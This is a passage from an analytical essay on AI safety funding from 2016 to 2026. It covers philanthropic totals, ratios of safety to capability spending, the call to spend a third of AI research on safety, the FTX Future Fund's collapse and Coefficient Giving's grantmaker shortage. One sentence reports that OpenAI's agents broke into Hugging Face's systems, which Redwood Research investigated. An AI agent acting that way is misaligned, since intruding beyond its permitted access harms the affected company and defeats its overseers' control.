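| 2017 | 9.09 | Farquhar | Same, but a forecast |
| 2019 | 40 | 80,000 Hours | Money from effective altruist donors |
| 2020 | 50 | Hilton | Spending on the worst risks from AI |
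| 2022 | 117 | McAleese | Grants from four funds, no company teams |
| 2023 | 80 | McAleese | Grants from three funds, no company teams |
| 2024 | 111 | McAleese | Grants from eight named funders, including one government agency, no company teams |
| 2025 | 566 | Manifund | Grants from philanthropic funders, including security, policy and fieldbuilding, no company teams |
| 2026 | 1,852 | Manifund | Same, but partly forecasts and targets |

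Much of the apparent fivefold growth in funding between 2024 and 2025 comes from the table's change of source. Coefficient Giving's own figures for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding only doubled. Replacing McAleese's $63.6 million for Open Philanthropy with the funder's own figure of $168 million raises the 2024 total to about $216 million. McAleese also left out Longview, which moved less than $30 million that year. Including it would bring the 2024 total to at most $246 million, which would make the 2025 total 2.3 to 2.6 times as large.

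The fall in 2023 is real, since it followed the collapse of FTX, but large multi-year grants exaggerate both rises and falls. In 2021, for example, Open Philanthropy awarded Russell's centre at Berkeley $11 million over five years, all of which counts towards that year.

### A fair comparison with 2016

The 2025 total is 86 times Farquhar's figure for 2016, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Farquhar included company teams, which the bulletin leaves out, and the bulletin includes far more policy work, training and security.

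Technical work outside companies is the easiest to compare. In 2016, universities and non-profits spent $3.06 million on it. For 2025, the firmest number is the $157 million that Coefficient Giving gave to technical AI safety. Schmidt Sciences adds $10 million, all for research. The other funders do not publish a technical share. If theirs matched Coefficient Giving's 38%, they would add about $57 million, for a total of $224 million. This is close to Chuzeville's $220 million for strict AI safety, although his definition may differ.

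| Comparison | 2016, $ million | 2025, $ million | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published totals | 6.56 | 566 | 86 times |
| All work, without company teams | 4.96 | 566 | 114 times |
| Technical work, without company teams | 3.06 | 224 | 73 times |
| Technical work, with company teams | 4.66 | 287 | 62 times |

The last row counts the 105 company researchers on the September 2025 list at $600,000 each. Using Olson's count of 373 safety staff instead would raise the 2025 figure to $448 million and the growth factor to 96, but her count probably includes people who don't do technical research.

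Counting only Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences still gives 55-fold growth in funding for technical work outside companies. So the guess about other funders' technical share affects the size of the estimate, but not the conclusion that funding grew a lot.

Timing matters about as much, because the 2025 figures count grants when the funder awards them, and Coefficient Giving's recent grants often last two or three years. Epoch AI's $68 million, for instance, covers three. If grantees spent half of each technical grant in the year of the award and half in the next, Coefficient Giving's grants would have paid for about $102 million of technical work in 2025, because the spending would combine half of that year's grants with half of the much smaller 2024 total. The total for technical work outside companies would then fall from $224 million to $168 million, and growth since 2016 would fall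 from 73 times to 55 times. US prices also rose by about a third over the period, so growth in real terms would be about 40 times.

Wider definitions therefore explain only a small part of the growth. Excluding company teams, funding for all kinds of work grew 114 times and funding for technical work grew 73 times, so the broader scope inflates the growth figure by a factor of about 1.6. If non-technical work had kept its 2016 share of 38%, the 2025 total would have been about $362 million instead of $566 million. Some of the extra $204 million is real growth in policy and training work that Farquhar would have counted had it existed in 2016.

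Nobody has published a total for technical safety in 2026. Technical safety made up 45% of the $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025. If the share is the same in 2026, its $1 billion includes about $450 million for technical work, nearly 150 times what universities and non-profits spent on it in 2016. Much of that money will pay for work in 2027 and 2028.

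## The comparison with spending on AI capabilities, then and now

Safety funding has grown enormously since 2016, but so has spending on AI capabilities, and people who think the field is still neglected often point to the gap between the two. Olson wrote that investment in safety roles looks like "a rounding error" next to the money spent on making AI more powerful. According to Globaia's *Artificial Intelligence Observatory*, capability spending is 200 to 1,200 times safety spending, depending on how you count.

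People use this ratio to argue that an extra dollar for safety would do a lot of good, and that safety research is falling behind the systems it is meant to make safe. Both arguments depend on what counts as capability spending, which can include anything from university grants to new data centres.

### Capability spending in 2016

AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research* lists several figures for 2016. The largest total for private money, from the data company CB Insights, is about $5 billion invested in AI startups across 658 deals. AI Impacts did not check this figure. It includes startups that applied existing AI to healthcare or advertising, which does little to make AI more capable. It also leaves out research that big companies paid for themselves, such as Google's spending on DeepMind.

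The US National Science Foundation (NSF) expected to spend a much smaller amount, $194.9 million, on its Division of Information and Intelligent Systems. Only one of the division's three programmes, Robust Intelligence, is mainly about AI. If that programme got a third of the money, its share would be about $65 million.

DeepMind's and OpenAI's own costs are a third option. They came to about $202 million, nearly all of it at DeepMind. Dividing each figure by Farquhar's safety total of $6.56 million gives very different answers:

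| Capability figure for 2016 | $ million | Ratio to safety spending |
|---|---|---|
| Equity deals with AI startups | 5,000 | 762 to 1 |
| DeepMind and OpenAI, all costs | 202 | 31 to 1 |
| NSF's intelligent-systems division | 195 | 30 to 1 |
| A third of that division | 65 | 10 to 1 |

Farquhar's total is also uncertain, but this affects the ratio less than the choice of what to compare it with. Plausible corrections to the total put the top ratio between about 550 and 970, while using the NSF division instead of startups divides it by 26. The Pentagon reportedly meant to request $12–15 billion for AI weapons in its 2017 budget. Using that figure gives a larger ratio, about 2,000 to one, but it was a planned request, and much of the money might have bought weapons instead of research.

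The two labs are probably the best comparison for catastrophic risk, because they were openly trying to build general AI. But the row omits Google Brain and Facebook's AI researchers.

### Research spending at the leading labs

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on computing for research and training, $2.7 billion on computing to serve customers, and $2.9 billion on staff and other costs. Epoch AI based these estimates on press reports of the company's projections and calls them somewhat speculative.

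OpenAI is bigger. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. That puts 2025 at about $17 billion. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of that went to research and development, down from three-quarters in 2024. Together, the two labs therefore spent about $12.4 billion on research computing in 2025.

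Sacra, which analyses private companies, reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.4 billion a year earlier. If the last quarter matches the third, the year's total will be about $28.7 billion. Gan calculates from Anthropic's stock market filing that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of the year went to uses other than serving paying customers. At that share, spending on those uses would be about $20.9 billion for the full year. This is probably too high for research alone, because it includes free users and the company's internal use of its models. Adding half of OpenAI's $50 billion brings the total for the two labs to about $46 billion.

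Adding company teams at $600,000 per person brings Manifund's totals to $629 million for 2025, using the September 2025 list, and $2.08 billion for 2026, using Olson's count. With these totals, the labs' spending on research computing is 20 times safety spending in 2025 and 22 times in 2026.

The $600,000 rate covers little computing. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If that share held all year, Anthropic's safety computing would cost about $1.25 billion, or $0.86 billion if only half of its compute went to research. Either amount is at least about four times what the salary-based method gives for safety teams at all four companies in Olson's count. Including this computing would lower the 2026 ratio from 22 to about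 14.

One week is a small sample, though, and Gan notes that Anthropic relied on best-effort labels to decide which work counted as safety. The company also runs its computing as one pool and does not normally plan it by type of work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular public reporting of how compute is allocated, and the company expects its own figures to change if the labs agree to slow down.

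### Data-centre investment

Capital spending gives the largest ratios. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, added up the capital spending that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect for 2026 and got $720–740 billion. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. The midpoint of the forecast is about 350 times the $2.08 billion of safety spending.

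Mixing years can inflate the ratio. Dividing the 2026 forecast by safety spending in 2025 gives 1,160 to one, close to the top of Globaia's range. If both figures came from the same year, a ratio of 1,200 to one would require about $2.5 trillion of capability spending.

Even 350 overstates the effort to make AI more capable. Much of this capacity will serve customers, and some of the money pays for things unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. The labs also rent much of their computing from these companies, so adding this spending to the labs' own would count some chips twice, once when Microsoft or Amazon buys them and again when a lab pays to use them.

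### Whether the ratio has fallen

| Capability figure | 2016 ratio | 2026 figure, $ billion | 2026 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity raised by AI startups | 762 | At least 187 | At least 90 |
| Two leading labs | 31 | 46 | 22 |
| NSF's intelligent-systems division | 30 | 0.46 (projected) | 0.2 |
| Capital spending by four companies | – | 730 | 350 |

The $187 billion covers only two funding rounds, $122 billion for OpenAI and $65 billion for Anthropic, so the true ratio for startups is higher than 90. But the ratio has almost certainly fallen on this measure, because startups would have to raise about $1.6 trillion in 2026 to bring it back to 762.

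Equity has also become a worse guide to research spending. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Equity figures include this unspent money but leave out revenue, which pays for much of Anthropic's research.

The NSF figure for 2026 is a projection that assumes the division kept growing at its long-run rate of 9% a year. If the projection were wrong by a factor of ten, the ratio would be about 2 instead of 30, which would not change the direction of the comparison.

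When only the labs are compared, the two years are much closer. The 2016 figure covers all of DeepMind's and OpenAI's costs, while the 2026 figure covers only computing. If research staff and other research costs add 40% to the labs' computing bill, the ratio returns to 31. Counting Anthropic's safety computing as well lowers it to about 20. The ratio seems more likely to have fallen than risen, but the errors are large enough that it may not have changed. It did not fall between 2025 and 2026, because the labs' research computing grew slightly faster than safety funding, which more than tripled.

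The share of lab staff working on safety seems to have grown. It was roughly 1% at DeepMind in 2016, and Olson's figure for four companies in 2026 is 3.4%, although her definition may be looser.

The two leading labs outspent the whole safety field by about $195 million in 2016 and by about $44 billion in 2026.

### The proposal to spend a third on safety

The best-known argument for caring about safety's share of AI spending comes from 25 researchers, including the machine-learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Their paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), called on big technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. *Science* published it in May 2024. Jan Brauner, a co-author, said in a University of Oxford press release (2024) that the AI world was treating safety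 and ethics "as an afterthought".

Their main reason is that safety does not improve automatically as models become more capable. They expect problems such as overseeing a system that produces false but convincing answers to need dedicated research, whereas companies can make models more capable by training bigger ones with more computing power. Some of these problems get worse as models improve. A company that has not solved them must either risk building an unsafe system or fall behind less careful competitors. They also argue that preparing too late would be far worse than preparing too early.

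They estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety, which agrees with ETO's later figure of roughly 2%. But they gave no calculation for the figure of a third, and only described it as comparable to what companies and funders spend on capabilities.

A third of OpenAI and Anthropic's spending on research computing alone would be about $4.1 billion in 2025 and $15 billion in 2026. However, the proposal covers much more than AI safety in the narrow sense, including reducing bias, representing the values of different populations, and defending against influence operations and cyberattacks. A company could reach a third partly by counting work it already does.

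Recent events have made the argument about keeping pace more persuasive. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Its researchers attributed much of the speed-up to help from AI. In September, during the assessment, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow capability work so that safety measures could catch up. Safety research could keep pace with capability work if AI speeds up both equally, but safety researchers would still have less calendar time before each new system arrives.

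Gan has built a model in which safety's share matters directly. Safety research produces knowledge, and knowledge lowers the risk of losing control of AI. How fast knowledge grows depends on the share of compute that goes to safety, not the amount:

learning speed = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

Learning speed is 1 when the share of compute is 5%. Doubling the share to 10% raises the speed to about 1.2, and increasing it to a third raises the speed to about 1.8. If a lab doubles its total compute but keeps the share at 5%, it learns no faster than before. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, because the lab also learns by studying models it has already released.

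A constant share also appears wasteful in the model. In its main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% when safety gets 5% of compute throughout. A constant share of 14.8%, with the extra compute taken from customers, lowers this to 58%. For the same loss of service to customers, a plan that starts with more than a third of compute on safety and then cuts back lowers it to 51%, because early knowledge protects against all the later danger. These figures depend on assumed inputs, several taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model assumes that learning depends on safety's share of compute, so its results are not evidence that it does.

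Labs and governments have mostly avoided binding commitments to reserve a share of compute for safety research. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. The pledge did not cover later purchases, so it shrank as a share of OpenAI's compute when the company bought more. Six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that commits them to monitoring their models' capabilities and alignment, but the accord reserves no compute for safety research. The AI Futures Project has proposed minimum shares. Enforcing them would be difficult because a regulator would have to separate safety research from capability research, and some projects are both.

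### Why a high ratio does not show neglect

On the logarithmic curve, the value of an extra safety dollar depends on current safety spending, and capability spending does not come into it.

Even if safety has to keep pace with capabilities, more capability spending may not make an extra dollar of safety spending more valuable. Let S be safety spending and C be capability spending, and suppose the share of the problem solved grows as k × ln(S/C). Since ln(S/C) equals ln(S) − ln(C), an extra dollar of safety spending adds k/S, regardless of C. A tenfold increase in capability spending would leave less of the problem solved, but it would not change the effect of an extra dollar of safety spending.

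Another common way to model a contest is to make each side's chance of winning equal to its share of total spending. With S spent on safety and C on capabilities, safety's chance is S/(S + C), and an extra dollar for safety raises it by about C/(S + C)². When C is much larger than S, the increase is roughly 1/C, so doubling capability spending halves the value of the next safety dollar. In this model, a very high ratio of capability to safety spending gives a donor reason to expect less from a donation, even though the situation is more alarming.

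Capability spending can still affect a donor's choice. If it makes AI more dangerous, or brings the danger sooner, reducing the risk becomes more important. It can also raise the price of researchers and chips, so the same safety budget buys less work. But a donor who wants to know whether the field is neglected should look at safety spending itself. The ratio of capability to safety spending is more useful to a lab or a regulator, which can move resources between the two kinds of work.

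Another objection is that capability budgets already include a lot of safety work, broadly defined. One reader of an essay that cited $67 billion of capability spending asked whether that figure included work on reliability, security, monitoring and interpretability. The reader said that most of the AI work at their own job, which had nothing to do with alignment, was of this kind. The essay's author agreed.

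If 1% of the $5 billion that startups raised in 2016 paid for such work, counting that money as safety spending would cut the ratio from 762 to about 88. If the share was 10%, the ratio would be about 9. Under the narrow definition, the ratio stays at 762, because hardly any of those companies were trying to prevent a catastrophe. The objection therefore applies to people who switch definitions, using a narrow one for safety and then describing all other spending as an effort to make AI more powerful.

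Spending on hardware also distorts the comparison over time. Staff accounted for about 72% of DeepMind's costs in 2016, whereas computing accounted for about 70% of Anthropic's in 2025. Epoch AI found that research computing alone took 45% and 59% of expenses at the Chinese AI companies Minimax and Z.ai, respectively. Safety grants pay mostly for people, so a ratio based on current lab budgets largely compares spending on chips with spending on salaries. The ratio is much lower when based on headcounts, with about 28 other employees for each safety worker in Olson's count.

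Safety researchers still need computing power to run experiments on large models, though how much is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues argue that more computing power alone will not solve the main safety problems. If they are right, a safety programme could employ as many good researchers as a capability programme on a much smaller budget, which weakens the case for setting the target as a share of spending.

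## Whether extra money still buys as much

Donors need to know what the next dollar would achieve, and spending totals are only indirect evidence of that. Three episodes provide more direct evidence. In 2016, donors argued about how much more money the field could use. In 2022, a large new funder appeared and collapsed within the year. In 2025, Coefficient Giving more than tripled its technical grants, and its staff had to judge whether the new grants were as good as the earlier ones.

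### The 2016 argument over room for more funding

Musk's $10 million gift made some smaller donors hesitate. One of them, Topher Hallquist, thought the gift had made good uses for money harder to find, and saw a strong case for waiting to see its results. Gaensbauer (2016), in *Room For More Funding In AI Safety Is Highly Uncertain*, tried to estimate how much more funding the field could use.

An organisation's room for more funding is the most money it could put to good use over a set period, usually the next year. Gaensbauer guessed that all the AI safety groups on Andrew Critch's 2015 map of the field could together have made good use of $10–25 million in 2016. Farquhar later put that year's spending at $6.56 million, so by Gaensbauer's guess the field could have used 1.5 to 3.8 times what it spent.

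The most specific evidence came from MIRI. Its director, Nate Soares, had plans for spending up to $6 million in a year, at a time when its budget was about $1.8 million. If MIRI had received the full $6 million, that alone would have raised the field's spending to about $10.8 million, which is within Gaensbauer's range. The Oxford and Cambridge centres had too little money to run their organisations because most of their donors paid only for research.

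Gaensbauer also claimed that FLI could easily have granted more than twice as much as it did. A reader replied that Open Philanthropy had added only about $1 million to FLI's programme, and would have added more if it had seen more grants worth making. The reader was probably right, since the top-rated proposals had run out at about $7 million. But FLI could certainly have spent twice as much by funding weaker proposals, so room for more funding depends on how good a project has to be, and Gaensbauer never set a standard.

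Other people had suggested that the right amount to spend on AI safety was around $1 trillion. Gaensbauer thought this was absurd when nobody had a plan for getting from $10 million a year to $100 million. Gaensbauer also expected funding to grow faster than the number of projects that needed it, because organisations are cautious about expanding when they don't know how much they will receive in later years.

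### The rise and collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund opened in late February 2022 and planned to give away $100 million that year. According to *EA updates for April 2022*, a newsletter, this would put it at a similar level to Open Philanthropy. By mid-June it had already made $132 million of grants and investments across all its causes, as Beckstead and colleagues reported in *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (2022):

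| Programme | Grants | $ million | AI grants | AI, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | 31 | 60 | 11 |
| Open call for applications | 69 | 27 | 15 | 5 |
| Chosen by staff | 25 | 73 | 1 | 5 |
| **Total** | 262 | 132 | 76 | 20 |

(The amounts do not quite add up because of rounding.)

The fund's regranting programme gave more than 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each to pass on to projects they knew about. The fund set aside over $100 million for six months of regranting. About two and a half months in, regrantors had used $31 million, and more than half of them had made no grants. The fund's staff were happy with the regrants. They thought these were about as good as their other grants, and that most were opportunities they would not have found themselves.

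The open call went worse. More than 1,700 people applied, and the fund accepted 4%. Staff had hoped that technology founders from outside the field would start new projects if the money was easy to get, but most of the applications they liked came from people who already worked on these problems or belonged to the effective altruism movement. Some applicants asked for tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, but staff wanted projects that would start small and grow.

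This suggests that the field was short of founders even when it had plenty of money. But the call was open for only three weeks. One reader doubted that someone with a full-time job and no ties to the movement could come up with a good project in that time. Another followed FTX's founder on Twitter but heard about the fund only after the deadline.

The test was also smaller for AI safety than people tend to remember. By McAleese's figures, the fund added $32 million to the $85 million that the other three funds gave in 2022, an increase of 38%. One person later recalled that it had perhaps doubled the money available.

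FTX collapsed in November. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. In *Some comments on recent FTX related events*, Open Philanthropy announced a pause of about a month on most new commitments to AI safety, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community. It expected to raise its standards because it would receive more requests for funding. Its own capital had also fallen, partly because Meta's share price had dropped.

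Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees affected by FTX's collapse, including people who had received FTX money but wanted to set it aside for creditors. It gave the University of Maryland $350,000 over three years for Tom Goldstein's research on how neural networks generalise. It also gave individuals a total of $753,162 to help them change careers, so some of the people FTX had drawn into the field needed such help within a year.

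Readers of the announcement disagreed about what FTX's collapse meant for other donors. One argued that the field still had the same people, ideas and judgements about which projects were good, so an extra dollar should now achieve more than usual. On the logarithmic curve, the fall from $117 million in 2022 to $80 million in 2023 would make the next dollar worth 46% more. Another reader replied that a project wasn't worth saving just because FTX had funded it, and that the weakest projects might do better with three months' money to close down.

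We can't tell from the size of the grants whether extra money still buys as much, because a funder with less money will refuse more projects whether or not they would have done any good. One reader had suggested comparing projects that narrowly won funding with projects that narrowly missed it, a few years later. The fund had planned to review its regranting more systematically after October, but FTX collapsed the following month.

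### Coefficient Giving's grants in 2024 and 2025

The strongest claim that extra money still buys as much comes from *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (2025) by Jake Mendel, a grantmaker on Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team. Mendel reported that the team made $40 million of grants in 2024 and would make over $140 million in 2025. Company-wide figures published later show about the same growth. The team had tripled in size and roughly tripled its grants, and it thought the distribution of impact per dollar had "stayed about the same". It had funded about three times as much excellent work and three times as much work that only just met its standard.

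If the team is right, the usual assumption of logarithmic returns did not hold that year. Philanthropic funding for the whole field grew by a factor of 2.3 to 2.6, so under that assumption the next dollar should have been worth only about 40% as much as before.

One explanation is that the team lacked staff rather than money in 2024. In Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), staff admitted that they had been slow to expand technical grants and were now catching up. Good projects had presumably been waiting for staff to review them. The supply of projects had also grown, because progress in AI had attracted more qualified researchers and given them better tools. Neither explanation implies that the next dollar would have done as much good without the extra staff.

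Grantmakers can also help create projects. Mendel describes a researcher, Jason Gross, who asked for $10,000 of computing power for an experiment. Mendel encouraged him to think bigger and eventually gave him and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million. They founded Theorem, a startup that works on proving software correct, and say they would have been very unlikely to attempt something so ambitious without the grant. Mendel chose this example, so it may not be typical, and a startup's ability to raise money from investors doesn't show that it makes AI safer.

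The team's overall judgement deserves little weight for several reasons. Mendel was trying to recruit grantmakers, who would be less interested if the best grants had already been made. The team was also judging its own grants, and had to do so long before anyone could see the projects' results. Mendel gives no method or scores that would let an outsider check the judgement.

One critic, who had spoken to Coefficient Giving three times, thought most of its grantmakers did not understand the hardest technical parts of alignment well enough to recognise useful work on them. If so, the grants could look equally good in 2024 and 2025 because the team overlooked the same problems both times. Mendel's evidence better supports a weaker claim, that at $40 million the team had not run out of projects it wanted to fund.

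### Too few grantmakers, or too few projects

In March 2026, a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide, in full-time equivalents, were investigating and recommending AI safety grants. The grantmaker spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. Manifund's July list shows 109 AI safety staff at the funders it covers, including 70 at Coefficient Giving, but presumably not all of them investigate grants. If 30 to 60 people direct the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects for 2026, each handles an average of $31–62 million.

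Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on AI governance, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually means that millions of dollars sit in an account for another year. His team had closed a call for proposals so that staff could spend their time finding gaps in the field and recruiting people to fill them, which takes much more work per dollar than choosing between applications.

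On this account, an extra dollar given to Coefficient Giving would do very little until the organization hired someone to spend it. A good project could use the same dollar without that delay if the donor gave it directly. A shortage of grantmakers is therefore a reason for donors to be careful about where they send money, but it doesn't show that the field has enough.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes evaluated grants for SFF, found the shortage hard to believe. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. SFF hires temporary evaluators who investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars. Alexander argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, and if it doesn't, SFF should stop.

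Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation can have a funding gap for several reasons. It may want money from other donors, have a use for more money that does not meet Coefficient Giving's standard, have found new uses for money since its last grant, or be waiting in the queue. Another reader noted that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of Alexander's five, most of them within the past year.

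Four of the five were also on a list of places to give that Benjamin Todd published at the end of 2024. Their funding gaps may have persisted because nobody filled them, or because these organisations find new uses for more money as they grow.

Marcus Abramovitch, another critic, calculated that with about 1,400 people in AI safety and 50 grantmakers, each grantmaker would cover 28 people, or about three organisations of ten. Many of those 1,400 work at companies or in government and do not need grants, so the workload should be even lighter. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the relevant number was how many people could work on AI safety if funded. Abramovitch was not convinced, because on some views that number includes nearly everyone.

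More than 1,500 people applied in the hiring round, and several readers asked why Coefficient Giving did not accept slightly weaker candidates if the alternative was to leave millions unspent. Muehlhauser answered that managers' time is scarce too. One reader thought the $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 now looked fairly terrible and was a reason to make grants carefully. The reader would rather have seen Coefficient Giving examine that mistake in public than hire more of the field's talent.

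Aaron Scher thought the field had a lot of money and not many strong applicants. In that case, extra grantmakers are useful only if they can create good projects that would not otherwise exist. He had seen little evidence of how often they manage to do this, and suspected that it was hard.

Coefficient Giving's statements partly support him. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, it reported that funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to see. But in a spring 2026 hiring notice, it said it had more promising opportunities than it could evaluate. Both can be true if most proposals are in a few popular areas and others, such as AI policy in countries funders have neglected, attract hardly any. The Future Fund also found too few founders in 2022.

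By September 2026, Coefficient Giving was spending much faster. Most grants now needed approval from only one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after first talking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for an institute he is setting up. It had made most of its grants above $20 million since January. Slow procedures had therefore caused some of the shortage, and they were easier to fix than hiring. Staff time was still Coefficient Giving's main constraint, and it expected to keep refusing some good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets.

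### What the largest donor leaves out

More than half of philanthropic money for AI safety comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, which gives on Coefficient Giving's advice. Todd, in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, wrote that organisations often got 80% of their money from this one source. But Good Ventures had recently stopped funding several kinds of work:

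- many Republican-leaning think tanks
- work on problems that would remain even if AI were aligned, such as whether digital minds can suffer
- groups in the rationality community, including MIRI
- outreach to high school students

It also gave little or nothing to many think tanks outside the United States, which did not want to appear to be under American influence. As a foundation, it cannot legally contribute to political campaigns.

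Todd guessed that groups in these categories could reach only about a quarter of the available money. He had just served as a recommender for SFF, and estimated that in its latest round these groups had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as others to get funding. SFF had planned to give $5–15 million and gave over $19 million, which still did not fill all the funding gaps. These are one person's estimates from one round, but the logic is sound, because an extra dollar is worth more to a good group that the largest donor will not fund.

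Coefficient Giving agreed in October 2025 that other donors could do more good per dollar than Good Ventures, and estimated that the grants it recommended to them were typically 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' own marginal AI safety grants. Some of the best opportunities were outside Good Ventures' scope. A conservative policy group also gains more from a conservative donor, and a European group from a European donor, because the source of a group's money affects who will listen to it.

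Another reason is that many grantees want no more than half their money to come from one funder. A dollar from someone else then lets them accept another dollar from Good Ventures. This alone could explain the low end of the 2–5 range. But a donor should not take credit for the whole second dollar, because Good Ventures would probably have spent it on something else. Coefficient Giving was also seeking donors, so it had a reason to choose a high estimate.

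The funding gaps change over time. By October 2025, Good Ventures was willing to consider work on digital minds again, and more right-of-centre AI policy work. Todd had expected new donors to cover the most pressing gaps within a couple of years. According to Manifund, funders other than Coefficient Giving gave $157 million in 2025 and expected to give $852 million in 2026. Even if they give only half that amount in 2026, groups that Good Ventures will not fund have far more places to apply than when Todd wrote.

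### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the listing price (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that price, into a new Public Benefit Fund. Together, the founders' gifts and the fund would pay for about a century of AI safety grants at the rate Manifund expects for 2026.

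But nobody has promised AI safety any particular share. Charities working on global poverty and animal welfare also hope for some of the money, and one founder was reportedly planning a gift to a US government savings programme for children. The company has said it may use its fund for work on AI's effects on jobs. Bradley Olson (2026) reported in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that it intends to keep its own safety research inside the company.

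Small differences in that share matter a lot. Suppose the founders give their $112 billion away evenly over ten years. If 1% goes to AI safety, that adds $112 million a year, or 6% of what Manifund expects for 2026. If 10% does, that adds $1.12 billion a year, slightly more than Coefficient Giving expects to commit to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding this year.

Much of the money is also not available yet. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders' pledges are not legally binding, and their value depends on the share price. They were worth $37.8 billion at Anthropic's February 2026 valuation and about three times as much in November, and they could lose value as quickly.

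Anthropic matches gifts of shares from its employees, who number about 5,300, so they have some reason to give. An earlier programme gave three dollars for every dollar that early staff donated. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI fortunes to add around $40 billion a year to American philanthropy for all causes, but his projection assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public.

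The prospect of this money affects what a donor should do now. Coefficient Giving argues that a dollar today is worth more than one in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. If large gifts arrive in 2028, groups that grew in 2026 will be able to use them. The expected money may also fail to arrive. People left their jobs to start projects with money from FTX's Future Fund, and when it disappeared, more people were competing for the remaining funding. The wealth of seven founders and thousands of employees is less likely to disappear all at once than the money from one exchange, but most of it is in the same shares.

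### Whether the money would favour the company's views

Some critics doubt that money from Anthropic's founders and staff would pay for the work that AI safety most needs. One expects these donors to share the company's assumptions that researchers can solve alignment within a few years and that building more capable AI helps them do it. The money would then go to technical research alongside AI companies, and hardly any to campaigns to stop or restrict them. The critic also fears that safety researchers would end up reassuring the public on the industry's behalf.

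The terms of the Public Benefit Fund give this some support, because Anthropic has ruled out using its shares for lobbying or political giving. But a company that lobbied through a charitable fund would attract a different complaint, and the rule does not cover the founders' personal gifts.

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points to a related problem. Independent groups that examine AI companies increasingly depend on fortunes made from those companies' shares. For example, Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, which helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, although he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. Redwood's work is a good sign that such groups can investigate a major lab, but investigating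 Anthropic would be a harder test than investigating its competitor OpenAI.

In an essay welcoming the new money, one writer accepted that most of it would probably go to technical work. She still thought alignment research was worth funding, even if nobody could be sure that the problem had a solution. She suggested that individual donors leave technical research to the larger funders and give to lobbying and advocacy groups, which large foundations can support only within tight legal limits. If the money does arrive and goes mostly to technical research, as the critics expect, the value of an extra dollar will fall much faster there than in advocacy.

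## Tests for when AI safety stops being neglected, and the dates they give

People who argue about whether AI safety is still neglected often have different tests in mind. In June 2023, Rockwell asked the EA Forum for a shared benchmark in *What would it look like for AIS to no longer be neglected?*, because well-informed people were giving opposite answers. The tests proposed in reply ranged from governments spending hundreds of billions of dollars to promising solutions arriving in time. Eli Rose, who worked at Open Philanthropy, objected that the test about solutions measures the chance of success, which belongs under tractability, and that neglectedness should mean the resources already going to the problem.

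Most positions in this and later debates rest on one of four tests: how AI safety compares with other global problems, how spending on it compares with spending on capabilities, what the next dollar achieves, and whether others would do the work anyway.

### Size against other global problems

Jackson Wagner proposed the strictest benchmark in the 2023 debate. Wagner would call AI safety non-neglected when it looked like the US military or the campaign against climate change. At that point, governments would spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on it, tens of thousands of people might work on strategy and laws alone, and many others would help because it was their job. Wagner thought that people who call AI safety "non-neglected" in conversation often mean only that it is no longer automatically the best thing to work on regardless of a person's other strengths.

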